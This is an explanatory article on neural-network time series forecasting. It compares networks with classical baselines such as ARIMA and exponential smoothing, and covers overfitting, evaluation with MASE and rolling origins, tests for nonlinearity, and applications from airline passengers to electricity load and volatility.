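# Forecasting time series with neural networks: methods, evidence and limits

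## What a neural forecaster is and what it has to beat

A time series is a sequence of measurements of one quantity at regular intervals, such as a shop's monthly sales or a city's hourly demand for electricity. Forecasting it means estimating its future values from its past ones. The classical statistical methods for this are short formulas, often with only two or three numbers to fit. Neural networks, which researchers have applied to the problem since the late 1980s, can follow far more complicated patterns and have anywhere from a handful to many millions of numbers to fit. Despite this flexibility, for most of their history they did not reliably forecast better than the classical methods. The useful question is therefore when a neural network forecasts better than a simple *baseline*, a method that a more complex one must beat to be worth using.

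Any forecast has a *forecast origin*, the last moment whose data the forecaster may use, and a *horizon*, the number of steps ahead that it must predict. A shop that uses its monthly sales through March to forecast June's sales has a March origin and a horizon of three months. Many series have a *trend*, which is a long-run movement up or down, or *seasonality*, which is a pattern that repeats with a fixed period, such as twelve months or seven days. The airline data, a standard teaching example, has both. It records the number of international airline passengers each month from January 1949 to December 1960. The totals climb from a little over 100,000 to a peak of 622,000, and the seasonal swings grow roughly in proportion to the level. Faraway and Chatfield (1998), in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, fitted more than a dozen networks to this series, and their results illustrate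 most of the ways neural forecasting can go wrong.

### The baselines

Write y(t) for the value at time t, T for the forecast origin, and ŷ(T + k) for the forecast k steps ahead. The *naive* forecast repeats the last value:

ŷ(T + k) = y(T)

The naive forecast, which repeats the last observed value, is hard to beat on any series that behaves like a random walk, especially prices. Neural networks generally did well in the Santa Fe competition, held in the early 1990s on series of several thousand observations. But Faraway and Chatfield report that on the competition's exchange-rate series, the network's forecasts were no better than a random walk's.

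The *seasonal naive* forecast repeats the value from the same season one cycle earlier, so that the forecast for next January is last January's figure:

ŷ(T + k) = y(T + k − m)

Here m is the length of the cycle, 12 for monthly data, and k is no larger than m. *Low-hanging fruit*, a textbook chapter on simple methods, states that this forecast is optimal when each observation depends only on the one a cycle earlier and random noise.

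*Exponential smoothing* (ETS) keeps a running level ℓ and corrects it a little with every new value:

ℓ(t) = α·y(t) + (1 − α)·ℓ(t − 1)

The forecast is the latest level. When expanded, the formula gives the most recent value the weight α, the one before it α(1 − α), the next α(1 − α)², and so on, so older values count less. Fuller versions add a slope and a seasonal component, each with its own smoothing parameter. The University of New Mexico's lecture slides *Exponential smoothing* date these methods to the 1950s and 1960s.

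*ARIMA* usually begins with *differencing*, which replaces a series by its changes from one step, or one season, to the next. It then forecasts the differenced series z with a linear formula in its own past values and its own past errors e:

ẑ(t) = c + φ₁·z(t − 1) + φ₂·z(t − 2) + … + θ₁·e(t − 1) + θ₂·e(t − 2) + …

The usual ARIMA model for the airline data takes logarithms, differences them by month and by year, and then fits only two parameters.

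*Theta* combines a long-run trend line with exponential smoothing. It won the M3 competition, a large public contest between forecasting methods. The last baseline, a *combination*, averages the forecasts of several methods. It is a baseline in its own right because their errors partly cancel.

### The network as a nonlinear autoregression

A linear autoregression forecasts the next value as a weighted sum of the last few. The simplest neural forecaster does the same with a bend in it. Its inputs are *lags*, earlier values of the series, and between the p lags and the output sits a *hidden layer* of h units:

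ŷ(t) = b + Σⱼ vⱼ · g( aⱼ + w₁ⱼ·y(t − 1) + … + wₚⱼ·y(t − p) ),  with the sum over units j = 1, …, h

Each unit forms its own weighted sum of the lags, adds a constant aⱼ, and passes the total through an *activation function* g. A common choice is the logistic function, g(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and is nearly straight in the middle. The forecast is a weighted sum of the units' outputs, plus a constant b. Because information flows only from lags to forecast, this is a *feed-forward* network. All of the nonlinearity is in g. Without the hidden layer, the network is an ordinary linear autoregression, as the University of New Mexico's *Advanced forecasting methods* slides note.

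Each of the h units has p weights for the lags, one constant and one weight to the output. The output has its own constant, so the total is h(p + 2) + 1 weights. A modest network for monthly data, with 12 lags and 4 units, has 4 × 14 + 1 = 57 weights. Ten years of monthly data contain 120 values, of which 108 have a full year of lags before them, so this network would have fewer than two training examples for each weight.

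Training means choosing the weights so that the network's one-step forecasts of the history are as close as possible to what happened, usually by minimising the sum of squared errors:

S = Σₜ ( y(t) − ŷ(t) )²

No formula gives the best weights directly, as one does for linear regression. *Gradient descent* searches for them. It starts from random weights, computes how S would change if each weight rose slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers S, and repeats:

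w ← w − η · ∂S/∂w

The step size η is the *learning rate*. The backpropagation algorithm computes the derivatives by applying the chain rule backwards from the output. Faraway and Chatfield used the same derivatives in a faster search method, but still warn that several hundred iterations may be necessary.

A network trained in this way predicts one step ahead. To forecast further ahead, a user can feed the forecast back in as though it were an observation and run the network again, or build a network with a separate output for each step. Faraway and Chatfield fed the forecasts back because that leaves fewer weights to estimate, but with this method an error in the first forecast is carried into the input for the second.

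### Universal approximation and what it leaves open

By the late 1990s there was enough work of this kind to need a survey, and later authors kept returning to *Forecasting with artificial neural networks* (Zhang, Patuwo and Hu, 1998). Zhang, Patuwo and Hu wrote that networks "provide a great deal of promise" but "also embody much uncertainty". Kourentzes and Crone (2010), in *Advances in forecasting with artificial neural networks*, list the four advantages that the survey claimed for networks: they learn from data with very few prior assumptions; they are nonlinear without requiring the analyst to know the form of the nonlinearity beforehand; they are universal function approximators; and they generalise, meaning that a trained network can infer the relation between inputs and outputs well enough to predict new cases, even when the data are noisy.

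Generalisation is the claim that matters for forecasting, and it does not follow from the other three. The other three concern what a network can represent or what the analyst need not assume, and a network that can represent anything may still forecast badly.

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) proved in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators* that networks with one hidden layer are "universal approximators". This means that for any continuous function f of p inputs, any closed and bounded region of input values, and any tolerance ε > 0, there is some number of hidden units and some set of weights for which the network's output stays within ε of f everywhere in the region. The result holds when g is any "squashing function", meaning one that rises from 0 to 1 without ever falling.

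Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, showed that under mild regularity assumptions the theorem holds if and only if g is not a polynomial. A cubic g fails, for example, because a weighted sum of such units is at most a cubic, however many units there are, and no cubic can follow a curve with ten bends. More surprisingly, any non-polynomial g that meets these assumptions is enough, which covers practically every activation function in use, including the hinge-shaped max(0, z) common in later networks.

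So if the next value of a series is a continuous function of the last p values, a large enough network can approximate that function over any bounded range. The theorem does not give the number of units needed for a given accuracy, as Hornik and colleagues state. It also shows only that good weights exist, not that training will find them. Faraway and Chatfield trained a small network, with lags 1 and 12, two units and nine weights, from many random starting points and got seven different solutions. The solutions' squared errors ranged from 2.30 to 2.51 on the history and from 0.33 to 0.44 on the following year, and the one that fit the history best did not give the best forecast.

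The theorem is about approximating a function, but a forecaster has only a finite number of noisy observations. Hornik and colleagues conclude that when a network fails in an application, the cause must be inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. Most time series lack such a relation. The theorem also applies only within a bounded region, so it gives no guarantee once a series with a trend moves beyond the range of values available for training.

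### Overfitting

Hornik and colleagues also proved in the same paper that a network with n hidden units can exactly fit n distinct input points with any target values, even coin tosses. A network with enough units can therefore reproduce the whole history it was trained on without containing any information about the future. *Overfitting* is a milder, more common version of this, in which a model fits the noise in the history along with the pattern and forecasts worse as a result.

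Faraway and Chatfield trained each model on the first eleven years of the airline data and forecast the twelve months of 1960 from a single origin, December 1959. The figures below are sums of squared forecast errors, with passengers in units of 100,000.

| Model | Fitted parameters | Error on the history | Error on 1960 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network, lags 1–13, 4 units | 61 | 0.26 | 4.12 |
| Network, lags 1–13, 2 units | 31 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
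| Network, lags 1, 12 and 13, 1 unit | 6 | 1.18 | 0.33 |
| Linear regression, lags 1, 12 and 13 | 4 | 1.18 | 0.32 |
| ARIMA | 2 | 1.08 | 0.39 |

The 61-weight network fits the history by far the best but gives by far the worst forecast. Its typical error on the history was about 5,000 passengers a month, half that of ARIMA, but over 1960 it was about 59,000, against 18,000 for ARIMA. Some of the increase arises because the errors on the history are all one step ahead, while the forecasts run to twelve. But the network also did worse than ARIMA when forecasting 1960 one month at a time, scoring 1.12 against 0.43. Its full-year forecast was even worse than that of a rule with nothing to fit, which scored 2.16 by assuming that each month's percentage change would repeat that of the same month a year before.

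Another pair of networks, both with lags 1, 2 and 12, shows how extra hidden units can make forecasts worse. Going from two hidden units to four lowered the error on the history from 2.17 to 1.91 but raised the error on 1960 from 0.34 to 6.82. When Faraway and Chatfield plotted the two fitted functions, the larger network's function followed the middle of the data more closely but bent down too far at high values. Because the series was growing, the forecasts had to be made at those high values.

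The linear regression, with four parameters and no nonlinearity, has the lowest error on 1960 in the table, though a gap of 0.01 over twelve months is too small to support a conclusion. Plots of the fitted networks suggest why it did so well. The surfaces were close to flat where most of the data lie, so there was little curvature for a network to model. This one short series shows that a good fit is not evidence of a good forecast, but it cannot show that networks forecast badly in general, and Faraway and Chatfield do not claim that they do.

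### Scoring a forecast

A fair test uses only outcomes that the model has not seen. The one-step "fitted values" that software prints often don't meet this standard, because the software estimates the model's parameters from all the data, including the values that the model appears to predict. The University of New Mexico's *Evaluating forecast accuracy* slides make this point.

A common measure is the *mean absolute scaled error*, or MASE. It divides a forecast's average absolute error by the average absolute error of a naive forecast on the history:

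MASE = mean of |y(T + k) − ŷ(T + k)| over the horizon ÷ mean of |y(t) − y(t − 1)| over the history

The division removes the unit of measurement, so we can average scores across series measured in passengers and series measured in dollars. For seasonal data, the denominator usually comes from the seasonal naive forecast instead.

Suppose the history is 10, 12, 11, 13 and the next two values are 14 and 15. On the history, the naive forecast misses by 2, 1 and 2, an average of 5/3. A forecast of 14 and 14 misses the outcomes by 0 and 1, an average of 0.5, and scores 0.5 ÷ 5/3 = 0.3. The naive forecast from the same origin, 13 and 13, misses by 1 and 2, an average of 1.5, and scores 0.9.

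The naive forecast itself has a MASE of 0.9 here, so a score below 1 does not show that a method beat it, though people often read it that way. MASE divides a method's mean absolute error over the whole test horizon by the naive forecast's mean absolute one-step error on the history. The test period can be easier or harder to forecast over that horizon than the history was one step at a time. The safe comparison is between a method's score and the baseline's score on the same outcomes.

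The example also shows that one test with two outcomes is weak evidence about which method forecasts better. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.5, started at the first value, ends at a level of 12 and scores 1.5 because it lags behind the rise. Extending the straight line from the first value to the last gives forecasts of 14 and 15 and a perfect score of 0.

The standard remedy is *rolling-origin evaluation*, which tests a method from several successive forecast origins, each time using only the data available then. With 48 months of data and a horizon of three, the first test might use months 1 to 36 to forecast months 37 to 39, the next would use months 1 to 37 to forecast months 38 to 40, and so on until the origin reaches month 45, giving ten tests instead of one. Svetunkov explains in *Rolling Origin* (2025) that with a single origin, an outlier or a sudden shift in level can be enough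 to put a poor model ahead of a better one. The horizon should suit the decision the forecast is for. In an example from SAS's *Rob Hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016), nothing can change supply or demand for the next two weeks, so the three-week-ahead forecast is the one to score.

Ordinary cross-validation holds out random portions of the data in turn, and it is the usual choice when observations are independent. Observations in a time series depend on one another, and *Evaluating time series forecasting models* (Cerqueira, Torgo and Mozetič, 2019) starts from this problem. A random split would also train the model on months that come after the ones it must predict.

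The airline study shows how much the forecast origin can matter. Several of the small networks beat ARIMA when forecasting from December 1959. When Faraway and Chatfield moved the origin back six months and forecast the last eighteen months of the series, none of the networks they tried did as well as ARIMA. The squared error of the network with one unit and lags 1, 12 and 13 rose from 0.33 over twelve months to 2.59 over eighteen. A reader who saw only the December result would have been misled, or at least far too confident that the networks were better.

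### From one network per series to one network for many

Kourentzes and Crone also list the research questions that closed the 1998 survey: how networks model time series in a way that gives better results than conventional methods, how to build a network systematically for a given problem, which training method is best for time series, and how sampling and data preparation affect the result. The first question presupposes that networks give better results, which was disputed in 1998. Five years earlier, Chatfield had published a short piece titled "Neural networks: Forecasting breakthrough or passing fad?", which Zhang and colleagues cite. His review of the evidence with Faraway found varying degrees of success.

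Twelve years after the survey, Kourentzes and Crone collected 126 papers from management science and forecasting journals and still described "a lot of scepticism" about whether networks give reliable forecasts. The series in those papers were often short; half had 234 observations or fewer. In one study they review, Markham and Rakes found that networks beat linear regression on large samples but lost to it on small ones. Other studies in the collection found that sample size was not important for accuracy, although more data helped reduce overfitting.

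One way to get more data is to fit a single model to many series together, which is called a *global model*. *Current Benchmarking Hinders Real Progress in Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a consensus among forecasters that neural networks are effective when a large collection of related series is available to train them. *Pretrained forecasters* are large networks, trained once on many series, that *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) and other recent comparisons apply to series absent from the training data. The common benchmarks for these models still include automatic versions of ARIMA and exponential smoothing as well as the seasonal naive forecast, according to *Foundation or Formula?* (2026). Older methods are still close behind the networks. On a marketplace's production data, *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026) reports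 an average MASE of 0.926 for TimesFM 2.5, a pretrained model from Google, 0.932 for DeepAR, a global network, and 0.988 for an exponentially weighted average of recent months.

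## Deciding whether a nonlinear model has anything to learn

A network can forecast better than a linear baseline only if the series contains a nonlinear pattern. Even then, modeling the pattern must reduce the error by more than estimating many weights from limited data increases it. One formula expresses both effects on the same scale.

### What a flexible model costs

Suppose that the next value y is a fixed function f of the lags x, plus noise ε with mean zero and variance σ²:

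y = f(x) + ε

Fitting a model to a history of n examples gives the forecast f̂(x). Another history from the same process would have given a slightly different forecast, so write f̄(x) for the average forecast over all such histories. The expected squared error is then

E[(y − f̂(x))²] = σ² + (f(x) − f̄(x))² + E[(f̂(x) − f̄(x))²]

This follows from writing the error as ε + (f − f̄) + (f̄ − f̂) and squaring it. The cross terms average to zero because the new noise is independent of the history and f̂ averages to f̄. The first squared term is the *noise*, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the *squared bias*, the error from a model with the wrong shape, such as a straight line fitted to a curve. The third is the *estimation variance*, which arises because the model's parameters depend on chance variation in the particular history used to fit them.

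In an ordinary linear regression with k coefficients, the estimation variance averages kσ²/n over the inputs in the history. The same formula is a rough guide for a network with k freely fitted weights, because the output changes almost linearly with each weight near the best weights. The table shows the resulting estimates, in multiples of the noise variance, for a linear model with 3 parameters and for the 57-weight network for monthly data from the previous section.

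| Training examples | Linear model, 3 parameters | Network, 57 weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.025 | 0.475 | 0.45 |
| 1,200 | 0.0025 | 0.0475 | 0.045 |
| 12,000 | 0.00025 | 0.00475 | 0.0045 |

With 120 examples, the variance of the curvature that the linear model misses must be about 0.45 times the noise variance for the network to match the linear model's accuracy. With 12,000 examples, about 0.0045 times is enough. If the ratio is 0.1, the network needs more than 540 examples, which is 45 years of monthly data but less than a month of hourly data. The noise level also matters, since halving the standard deviation of the noise quadruples the ratio for the same curvature.

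For short histories, k/n understates the error that estimating the network's parameters adds to its forecasts. In a linear regression with normally distributed inputs, the added error on new data, as a fraction of the noise variance, is closer to k/(n − k − 1), which is 0.92 for 57 parameters and 120 examples. The calculation also assumes that f stays the same after the forecast origin, which is often false. Still, it fits Markham and Rakes's finding that networks beat linear regression only on large samples.

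*Regularisation* weakens this arithmetic, because the weights are then no longer free. The usual form adds a penalty on large weights to the sum of squared errors, so that training minimises

S + α·Σ w²

Hippert and Taylor (2010), in *An evaluation of Bayesian techniques for controlling model complexity*, explain the effect. Small weights keep every hidden unit in the nearly straight middle of its S-shaped curve, and a large network is then no more complex than a linear regression. A better count than k is therefore the *effective number of parameters*,

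γ = Σᵢ λᵢ / (λᵢ + α)

Here λᵢ measures how firmly the data determine the i-th independent combination of weights. A combination determined mainly by the data counts as nearly one parameter, and one determined mainly by the penalty counts as nearly none. If γ is 10, the figure for the 57-weight network at n = 120 falls from 0.475 to about 0.08. However, the penalty adds some bias, and the forecaster has to choose α. Bayesian methods can estimate α from the training data, but Hippert and Taylor report conflicting opinions of the wider Bayesian approach they evaluate. Its critics were most doubtful about problems with few training examples per weight, which is where a forecaster with a short series most needs help.

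### Testing for neglected nonlinearity

Before building a network, an analyst can test whether a linear model misses any nonlinear structure in the series. The standard theory of significance tests does not apply if the analyst does this by fitting a network and checking whether its hidden units matter. If the series is linear, the hidden units' output weights are zero, so the weights inside the units have no effect on the forecast and the data cannot determine them.

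Lee, White and Granger got around this problem in 1993 by drawing the inner weights at random. Their test first fits a linear autoregression and keeps its residuals. It then computes the outputs of a few random hidden units at every date and regresses the residuals on the lags and these outputs. If the series is linear, the number of observations times the R² of that regression approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom for each added output. A large value means that nonlinear functions of the lags explain some of the variation that the linear model does not.

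Teräsvirta, Lin and Granger replaced the random draws with a Taylor expansion in the same year. A hidden unit with small weights is close to a cubic polynomial in its inputs, so their *Lagrange multiplier test* regresses the residuals on the lags and on the lags' squares, cubes and cross-products. This adds 7 terms with two lags and 442 with twelve, which is more terms than most monthly series have observations. *Forecasting with nonlinear time series models* (Kock and Teräsvirta, 2010) describes work on shorter polynomials that keep reasonable power when there are many variables.

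Rejecting linearity means that a linear function of the chosen lags does not fully describe the history. The cause may be a stable nonlinear relationship that a network could learn, but a few outliers or a shift in level can also lead to rejection. Alternating calm and turbulent periods can too, unless the analyst corrects for the changing variance.

Even a stable curve may not be worth modelling, because it takes less data to detect curvature than to estimate it with a network. For example, a series might provide 120 examples with two lags, and have curvature with a variance 0.1 times that of the noise, all of which the test's 7 polynomial terms can capture. The test statistic would average about 18, above the 5% critical value of 14.1, so the test would reject linearity more often than not. But a 57-weight network would add estimation variance of about 0.45 times the noise variance to recover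 that 0.1. The sensible response to such a rejection is a small nonlinear model, perhaps one with a single hidden unit.

The curvature may also matter too rarely. Kock and Teräsvirta describe a simulation by Lundbergh and Teräsvirta that used a *smooth transition autoregression* (STAR), a model that moves gradually between two linear regimes:

y(t) = −0.19 + 0.38 / (1 + e^(−10·y(t − 1))) + 0.9·y(t − 1) + 0.4·ε(t)

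This series stays near −1.9 or 1.9 and seldom crosses between them. Among a million simulated values, only 6,282 fell in a rapid transition. Lundbergh and Teräsvirta forecast the 20 steps after each of these values, when a nonlinear model should be most useful, using the 1,000 observations ending there. A STAR model with the true parameters beat a linear autoregression on the differenced series. When they estimated the parameters from the 1,000 observations, the STAR model lost its advantage beyond thirteen steps, even though its form was correct. The linear model had the wrong form, but differencing let it adapt quickly to a new level.

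### Macroeconomic series

Economic statistics are hard for a neural network to forecast because the series are short and noisy, and the economy itself changes. Swanson and White (1995), in *A Model Selection Approach to Real-Time Macroeconomic Forecasting*, forecast nine quarterly US series, including unemployment, corporate profits and gross national product. Their models used only the figures the government first published, so later revisions could not affect the forecasts. They made 45 forecasts at each of two horizons, one quarter and one year, for 1982 to 1993. The longest estimation window was 76 quarters. With that many observations, each free weight adds about 1.3% of the noise variance to the expected squared forecast error.

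To limit overfitting, Swanson and White added linear terms first and hidden units afterwards, stopping when the Schwarz information criterion, a measure of fit with a penalty for each parameter, no longer improved. They repeated this selection for every forecast. On the historical data, the networks had the best average criterion for all nine series, but out of sample they had the lowest mean squared error for only one, net exports. Reselecting the variables each quarter helped with several series, but that can be done with a linear model too.

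Networks did somewhat better in a much larger comparison, Stock and Watson's *A Comparison of Linear and Nonlinear Univariate Models* (1998), which tested 49 methods and several ways of pooling their forecasts on 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1996. The best single method was a linear autoregression that first tests whether to difference the series. According to Kock and Teräsvirta, the best network ranked around tenth of the 63 methods and pools. The pooled forecasts of all the nonlinear models did far better. One month ahead, they were among the five most accurate in just over half of the cases, the highest share of any method. At six and twelve months, the share fell to about a third, much the same as for pooled linear models.

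Kock and Teräsvirta conclude that the series contained some usable nonlinearity, but that it was too diffuse for any single model to capture. The error decomposition suggests that pooling also helps because averaging many nonlinear forecasts cancels much of their estimation variance. A pool can therefore benefit from nonlinearity that is too weak to offset the estimation variance of a single network.

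In *Linear models, smooth transition autoregressions and neural networks*, Teräsvirta, van Dijk and Medeiros (2005) used nonlinear models only where a test rejected linearity. They forecast 47 monthly series from the G7 economies at horizons of one to twelve months, respecifying every model once a year. For some series, the test never rejected linearity. The STAR models generally beat the linear autoregressions, but the neural networks' results were mixed. At long horizons, networks with Bayesian regularisation were more accurate than networks built up one unit at a time. This is some evidence that controlling the weights mattered more than choosing the number of units, though it comes from one set of series.

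Some network forecasts in this literature are absurd. Many of these networks add a linear autoregression to the hidden units. The hidden units can keep the forecast bounded within the range of the historical data, but outside that range their outputs flatten to constants and the linear part determines how the forecast changes. If that part is explosive, feeding forecasts back in as inputs makes them grow without limit, even for a series that looks stable. In related work, Swanson and White screened out such forecasts with an "insanity filter". Stock and Watson replaced any forecast outside the historical range with the historical mean.

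Kock and Teräsvirta compared linear and neural network forecasts in a simulation that should have strongly favored the networks. They generated 100 series of 600 observations each from a strongly nonlinear network that Medeiros, Teräsvirta and Rech had fitted to annual sunspot numbers. They let two selection procedures, QuickNet and Autometrics, choose hidden units from a pool that contained the true ones. One step ahead, the linear model's root mean squared error was 1.33 times that of the true model, compared with 1.17 for QuickNet and 1.02 for Autometrics. Five steps ahead, the linear model's ratio was 1.35, but a few explosive forecasts raised QuickNet's to 181. A filter that replaced wild forecasts with the last observed value reduced QuickNet's ratio to 1.52, but it also made reasonable forecasts worse, because the last value is a poor forecast for a series that cycles. Training a separate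 QuickNet model for the five-step horizon avoided the explosive forecasts and gave a ratio of 1.12 without any filter.

### Electricity load

Electricity demand depends on temperature in a way that is clearly nonlinear even without a test. Demand rises in cold weather because of heating and in hot weather because of air conditioning, so a plot of demand against temperature is roughly U-shaped. A straight line fitted to a U can come out almost flat and miss the effect altogether. The effect of temperature also depends on the hour and the day of the week. A single year of hourly data has 8,760 observations, so the 54 extra weights of the earlier example would add error equal to only 0.006 of the noise variance.

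Many early studies reported success with neural networks, but some researchers still doubted that anyone had systematically shown an advantage for them. In *Neural networks for short-term load forecasting* (2001), Hippert, Pedreira and Souza therefore reviewed papers from 1991 to 1999. Many of the networks were very large for their data, which raised the suspicion of overfitting. To investigate this, Hippert, Bunn and Souza compared large networks with regression-based methods on hourly demand in *Large neural networks for electricity load forecasting* (2005), and the large networks performed well. They suggest that large networks may be particularly suited to forecasting all 24 hours of a day together. As Kourentzes and Crone point out, forecasters avoid networks of this size in most other applications, so the result may depend on the properties of load data.

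A regression can also follow the U-shaped curve if the analyst gives it separate terms for cold and heat. A network saves the analyst the work of finding the right terms and interactions, but it will improve less on a careful regression than on a straight line.

The advantage can also disappear when the same quantity is measured on a smaller scale. *Forecasting Daily Household Electricity Demand in a Hot-Arid City* (2026) compares 24 model configurations on five years of daily data from 38 homes in Erbil, Iraq. The best methods cut the error of the seasonal naive forecast by 20 to 25%. Networks trained from scratch on these homes did not consistently beat exponential smoothing fitted to each home separately, although a pretrained forecaster, Chronos-2, was significantly the best one day ahead. Daily data from 38 homes give a network much less to learn from than hourly data from a grid, and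 each household's irregular behaviour, which averages out across a city, probably adds a good deal of noise.

Neural networks forecast electricity prices, which have sudden spikes, moderately better than linear models do. *Recurrent Neural Networks with Linear Structures for Electricity Price Forecasting* (2025) tested a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) on three years of German–Luxembourg prices. The network had a root mean squared error of 28.4, compared with 30.4 and 30.8 for two linear models. Adding the network to the linear models also improved their forecasts.

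### Chaotic series

The conditions most favourable to a network occur in series with strong curvature and almost no noise. A *chaotic* series follows an exact rule but looks random, because tiny differences in its starting point grow exponentially. The *logistic map* is a simple example:

x(t + 1) = 4·x(t)·(1 − x(t))

The series varies between 0 and 1, and the correlation between each value and the next is zero, so the best linear forecast is the mean. But the next value is an exact quadratic function of the current one, which a network with a few hidden units can fit closely. The linear model's squared bias equals the variance of the series, and the noise variance σ² is zero.

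The gain from a nonlinear model disappears at long enough horizons. In the logistic map, a small error doubles at each step on average, so an error of 0.001 grows to the size of the series' whole range in about ten steps. A better model extends accurate forecasts by only a few steps, because halving the initial error extends them by one step.

Lapedes and Farber trained networks on chaotic series in 1987 and reported errors orders of magnitude smaller than those of linear prediction or of polynomials in the lags. The Santa Fe competition gave a similar result on measured data. For one series, entrants received 1,000 measurements of the fluctuating intensity of a laser, a nearly noise-free physical system, and had to forecast the next 100. Eric Wan won with a neural network. The runner-up, Tim Sauer, searched the record for stretches resembling the latest one and fitted a local linear model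 to what followed them, so a network was not the only way to exploit the nonlinearity.

Gilpin's *Model scale versus domain knowledge in statistical forecasting of chaotic systems* (2023) made a far broader comparison, of 24 methods on 135 simulated chaotic systems. The natural unit of time for such systems is the *Lyapunov time*, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7. Forecasts from large general-purpose networks stayed accurate for up to two dozen Lyapunov times, much longer than those from classical methods. Methods with some physics built in kept an advantage when training data were scarce, so even without noise, a flexible model needs enough data to learn the rule behind a series.

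Economists have tried the same ideas with less success. Kock and Teräsvirta cite a study by Jaditz, Riddick and Sayers that forecast US industrial production by matching the latest stretch of data with similar earlier ones. The forecasts were generally more accurate than those of linear models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Exchange rates and volatility

Competition among traders leaves very little in past exchange rates that predicts the next change. If traders could tell from past prices that a currency would rise tomorrow, they would buy it today, and the price would rise at once. A random walk forecast, which has no parameters to estimate, therefore has almost no bias. Suppose past values could explain 0.1% of the variance of daily changes. A 57-weight network that captured all of it would still need more than 57,000 trading days of data, or over two centuries,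 to make up for the error from estimating its weights.

Kuan and Liu found in 1995 that networks beat a random walk on daily exchange rates, though the network in the Santa Fe competition did not. In *Modelling exchange rates*, Medeiros, Veiga and Pedreira rejected linearity in ten of fourteen monthly series. By itself, such a rejection is little evidence that the direction of the next move can be predicted, since exchange rates have calm and turbulent periods that can cause these tests to reject linearity.

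Those periods do make *volatility*, the typical size of price movements, predictable. Turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days, and traders cannot remove this pattern by buying or selling the currency, because a forecast of large movements does not show which way the price will go. Analysts calculate a day's *realised variance* by adding up its squared five-minute returns, and take the square root to get realised volatility.

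The standard benchmark for forecasting it is a regression on three averages of the past, over the last day, week and month. The *Log-HAR* version works in logarithms:

log σ̂(t + 1) = β₀ + β₁·log σ(t) + β₂·log σ₅(t) + β₃·log σ₂₂(t)

Here σ₅ and σ₂₂ are average volatilities over the last 5 and 22 trading days. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (Brini, July 2026) compared eight econometric models of this general kind with nine pretrained forecasters on 40 US stocks, five currency pairs and five futures contracts. Brini re-estimated the econometric models' parameters every day on the latest 1,000 days, and gave the pretrained models at most the same 1,000 days as input, with no fitting.

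Brini's main measure of error, *QLIKE*, compares the realised variance RV with the forecast variance F:

QLIKE = RV/F − log(RV/F) − 1

QLIKE penalises underestimates more heavily than overestimates. A forecast of half the actual variance gives a loss of 0.31, and a forecast of twice the actual variance gives a loss of 0.19. The table shows each model's QLIKE divided by that of Log-HAR, averaged over the 50 assets, so a figure below 1 means the model did better than Log-HAR.

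| Model | 1 day | 5 days | 22 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAR (without logarithms) | 0.999 | 1.008 | 1.068 |
| TTM | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.988 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 0.997 | 1.060 | 1.149 |
| Sundial | 0.999 | 1.087 | 1.183 |
| Moirai 2.0 | 1.039 | 1.113 | 1.260 |
| Lag-Llama | 1.535 | 1.588 | 1.024 |

Only TTM, the smallest of the nine with under a million weights, beat Log-HAR at every horizon, and its margin was under 2%. Six of the nine did not beat Log-HAR at any horizon. This ranking depends on the error measure. Several pretrained models beat Log-HAR on mean squared error, but their variance forecasts were too low, which QLIKE penalizes. When Brini corrected the average level of every model's forecasts, TTM's advantage disappeared at one and five days but remained at 22.

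A series can thus be highly predictable even when a network forecasts it little better than a simple linear model. Most of what is predictable in volatility is its persistence, which Log-HAR captures well with four coefficients fitted to logarithms. A pretrained network doesn't have to estimate its weights from only 1,000 days of data, but the patterns it learned from other kinds of series may not suit this one, and the wide variation in the pretrained models' results suggests that often they do not. For an investor who aims to hold volatility constant, TTM's advantage over Log-HAR was worth a few hundredths of a percent of wealth a year, before trading costs. But the two models make different errors, and a simple average of their forecasts matched the best single model at every horizon.

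## Preparing trend, seasonality and scale

A neural network can fail on a series with a clear pattern if future values lie outside the range of past ones, as happens with any lasting trend. Forecasters therefore usually transform a series before training and reverse the transformation on the forecasts. Each transformation assumes that something about the series, such as its monthly growth or seasonal pattern, will stay the same after the forecast origin.

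### Beyond the training range

Take a series that rises by 10 a month from 100 to 200. A network whose only input is the previous value has to learn to add 10. With a single logistic unit, training might arrive at something like

ŷ(t) = 55 + 200·g( (y(t − 1) − 145) / 50 )

This formula fits the history with every error smaller than 3. But g never exceeds 1, so no forecast can exceed 255, and the curve starts to flatten well below that. Feeding each forecast back in as the next input gives 205, 209, 211 and 213 for the next four forecasts, and later ones level off near 216. If the trend continues, the series will reach 320 within a year. Feeding in new actual values would not solve the problem, because the network would forecast 246 from an actual value of 300, a steep decline even if the series had levelled off at 300.

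If we train the network on the monthly changes instead, every input and target is 10, so the network learns to output 10. Adding these changes cumulatively to the last level gives 210, 220, 230 and so on. The network itself is no better than before, but its inputs and outputs now stay within the training range.

The flattening is a general property of bounded units. Ziyin, Hartwig and Ueda proved in *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) that a network of tanh units (S-shaped, like the logistic) approaches a constant as its inputs move far away in any direction, whatever its depth. Dakhmouche and Gorji showed in *Why Can't Neural Networks Master Extrapolation?* (2025) that networks with one input approach the constant exponentially fast, at a rate that depends on the weights. If the inner weights are small, the output stays close to a straight line for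 longer.

Networks of hinge-shaped units, called ReLU, instead approach a straight line outside the training data, and do so almost immediately according to *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020). They can therefore continue a linear trend, but only as accurately as they have learned the slope at the edge of the data. In the example, the correct slope is 1. A network that fits the last training value exactly forecasts 287 after twelve months if its slope beyond that value is 0.95, and 367 if its slope is 1.05. Networks with smoother activation functions are harder to predict. A GELU unit flattens on one side and rises on the other, but *Exactness at Inference* (2026) reports a GELU network that diverged on both sides.

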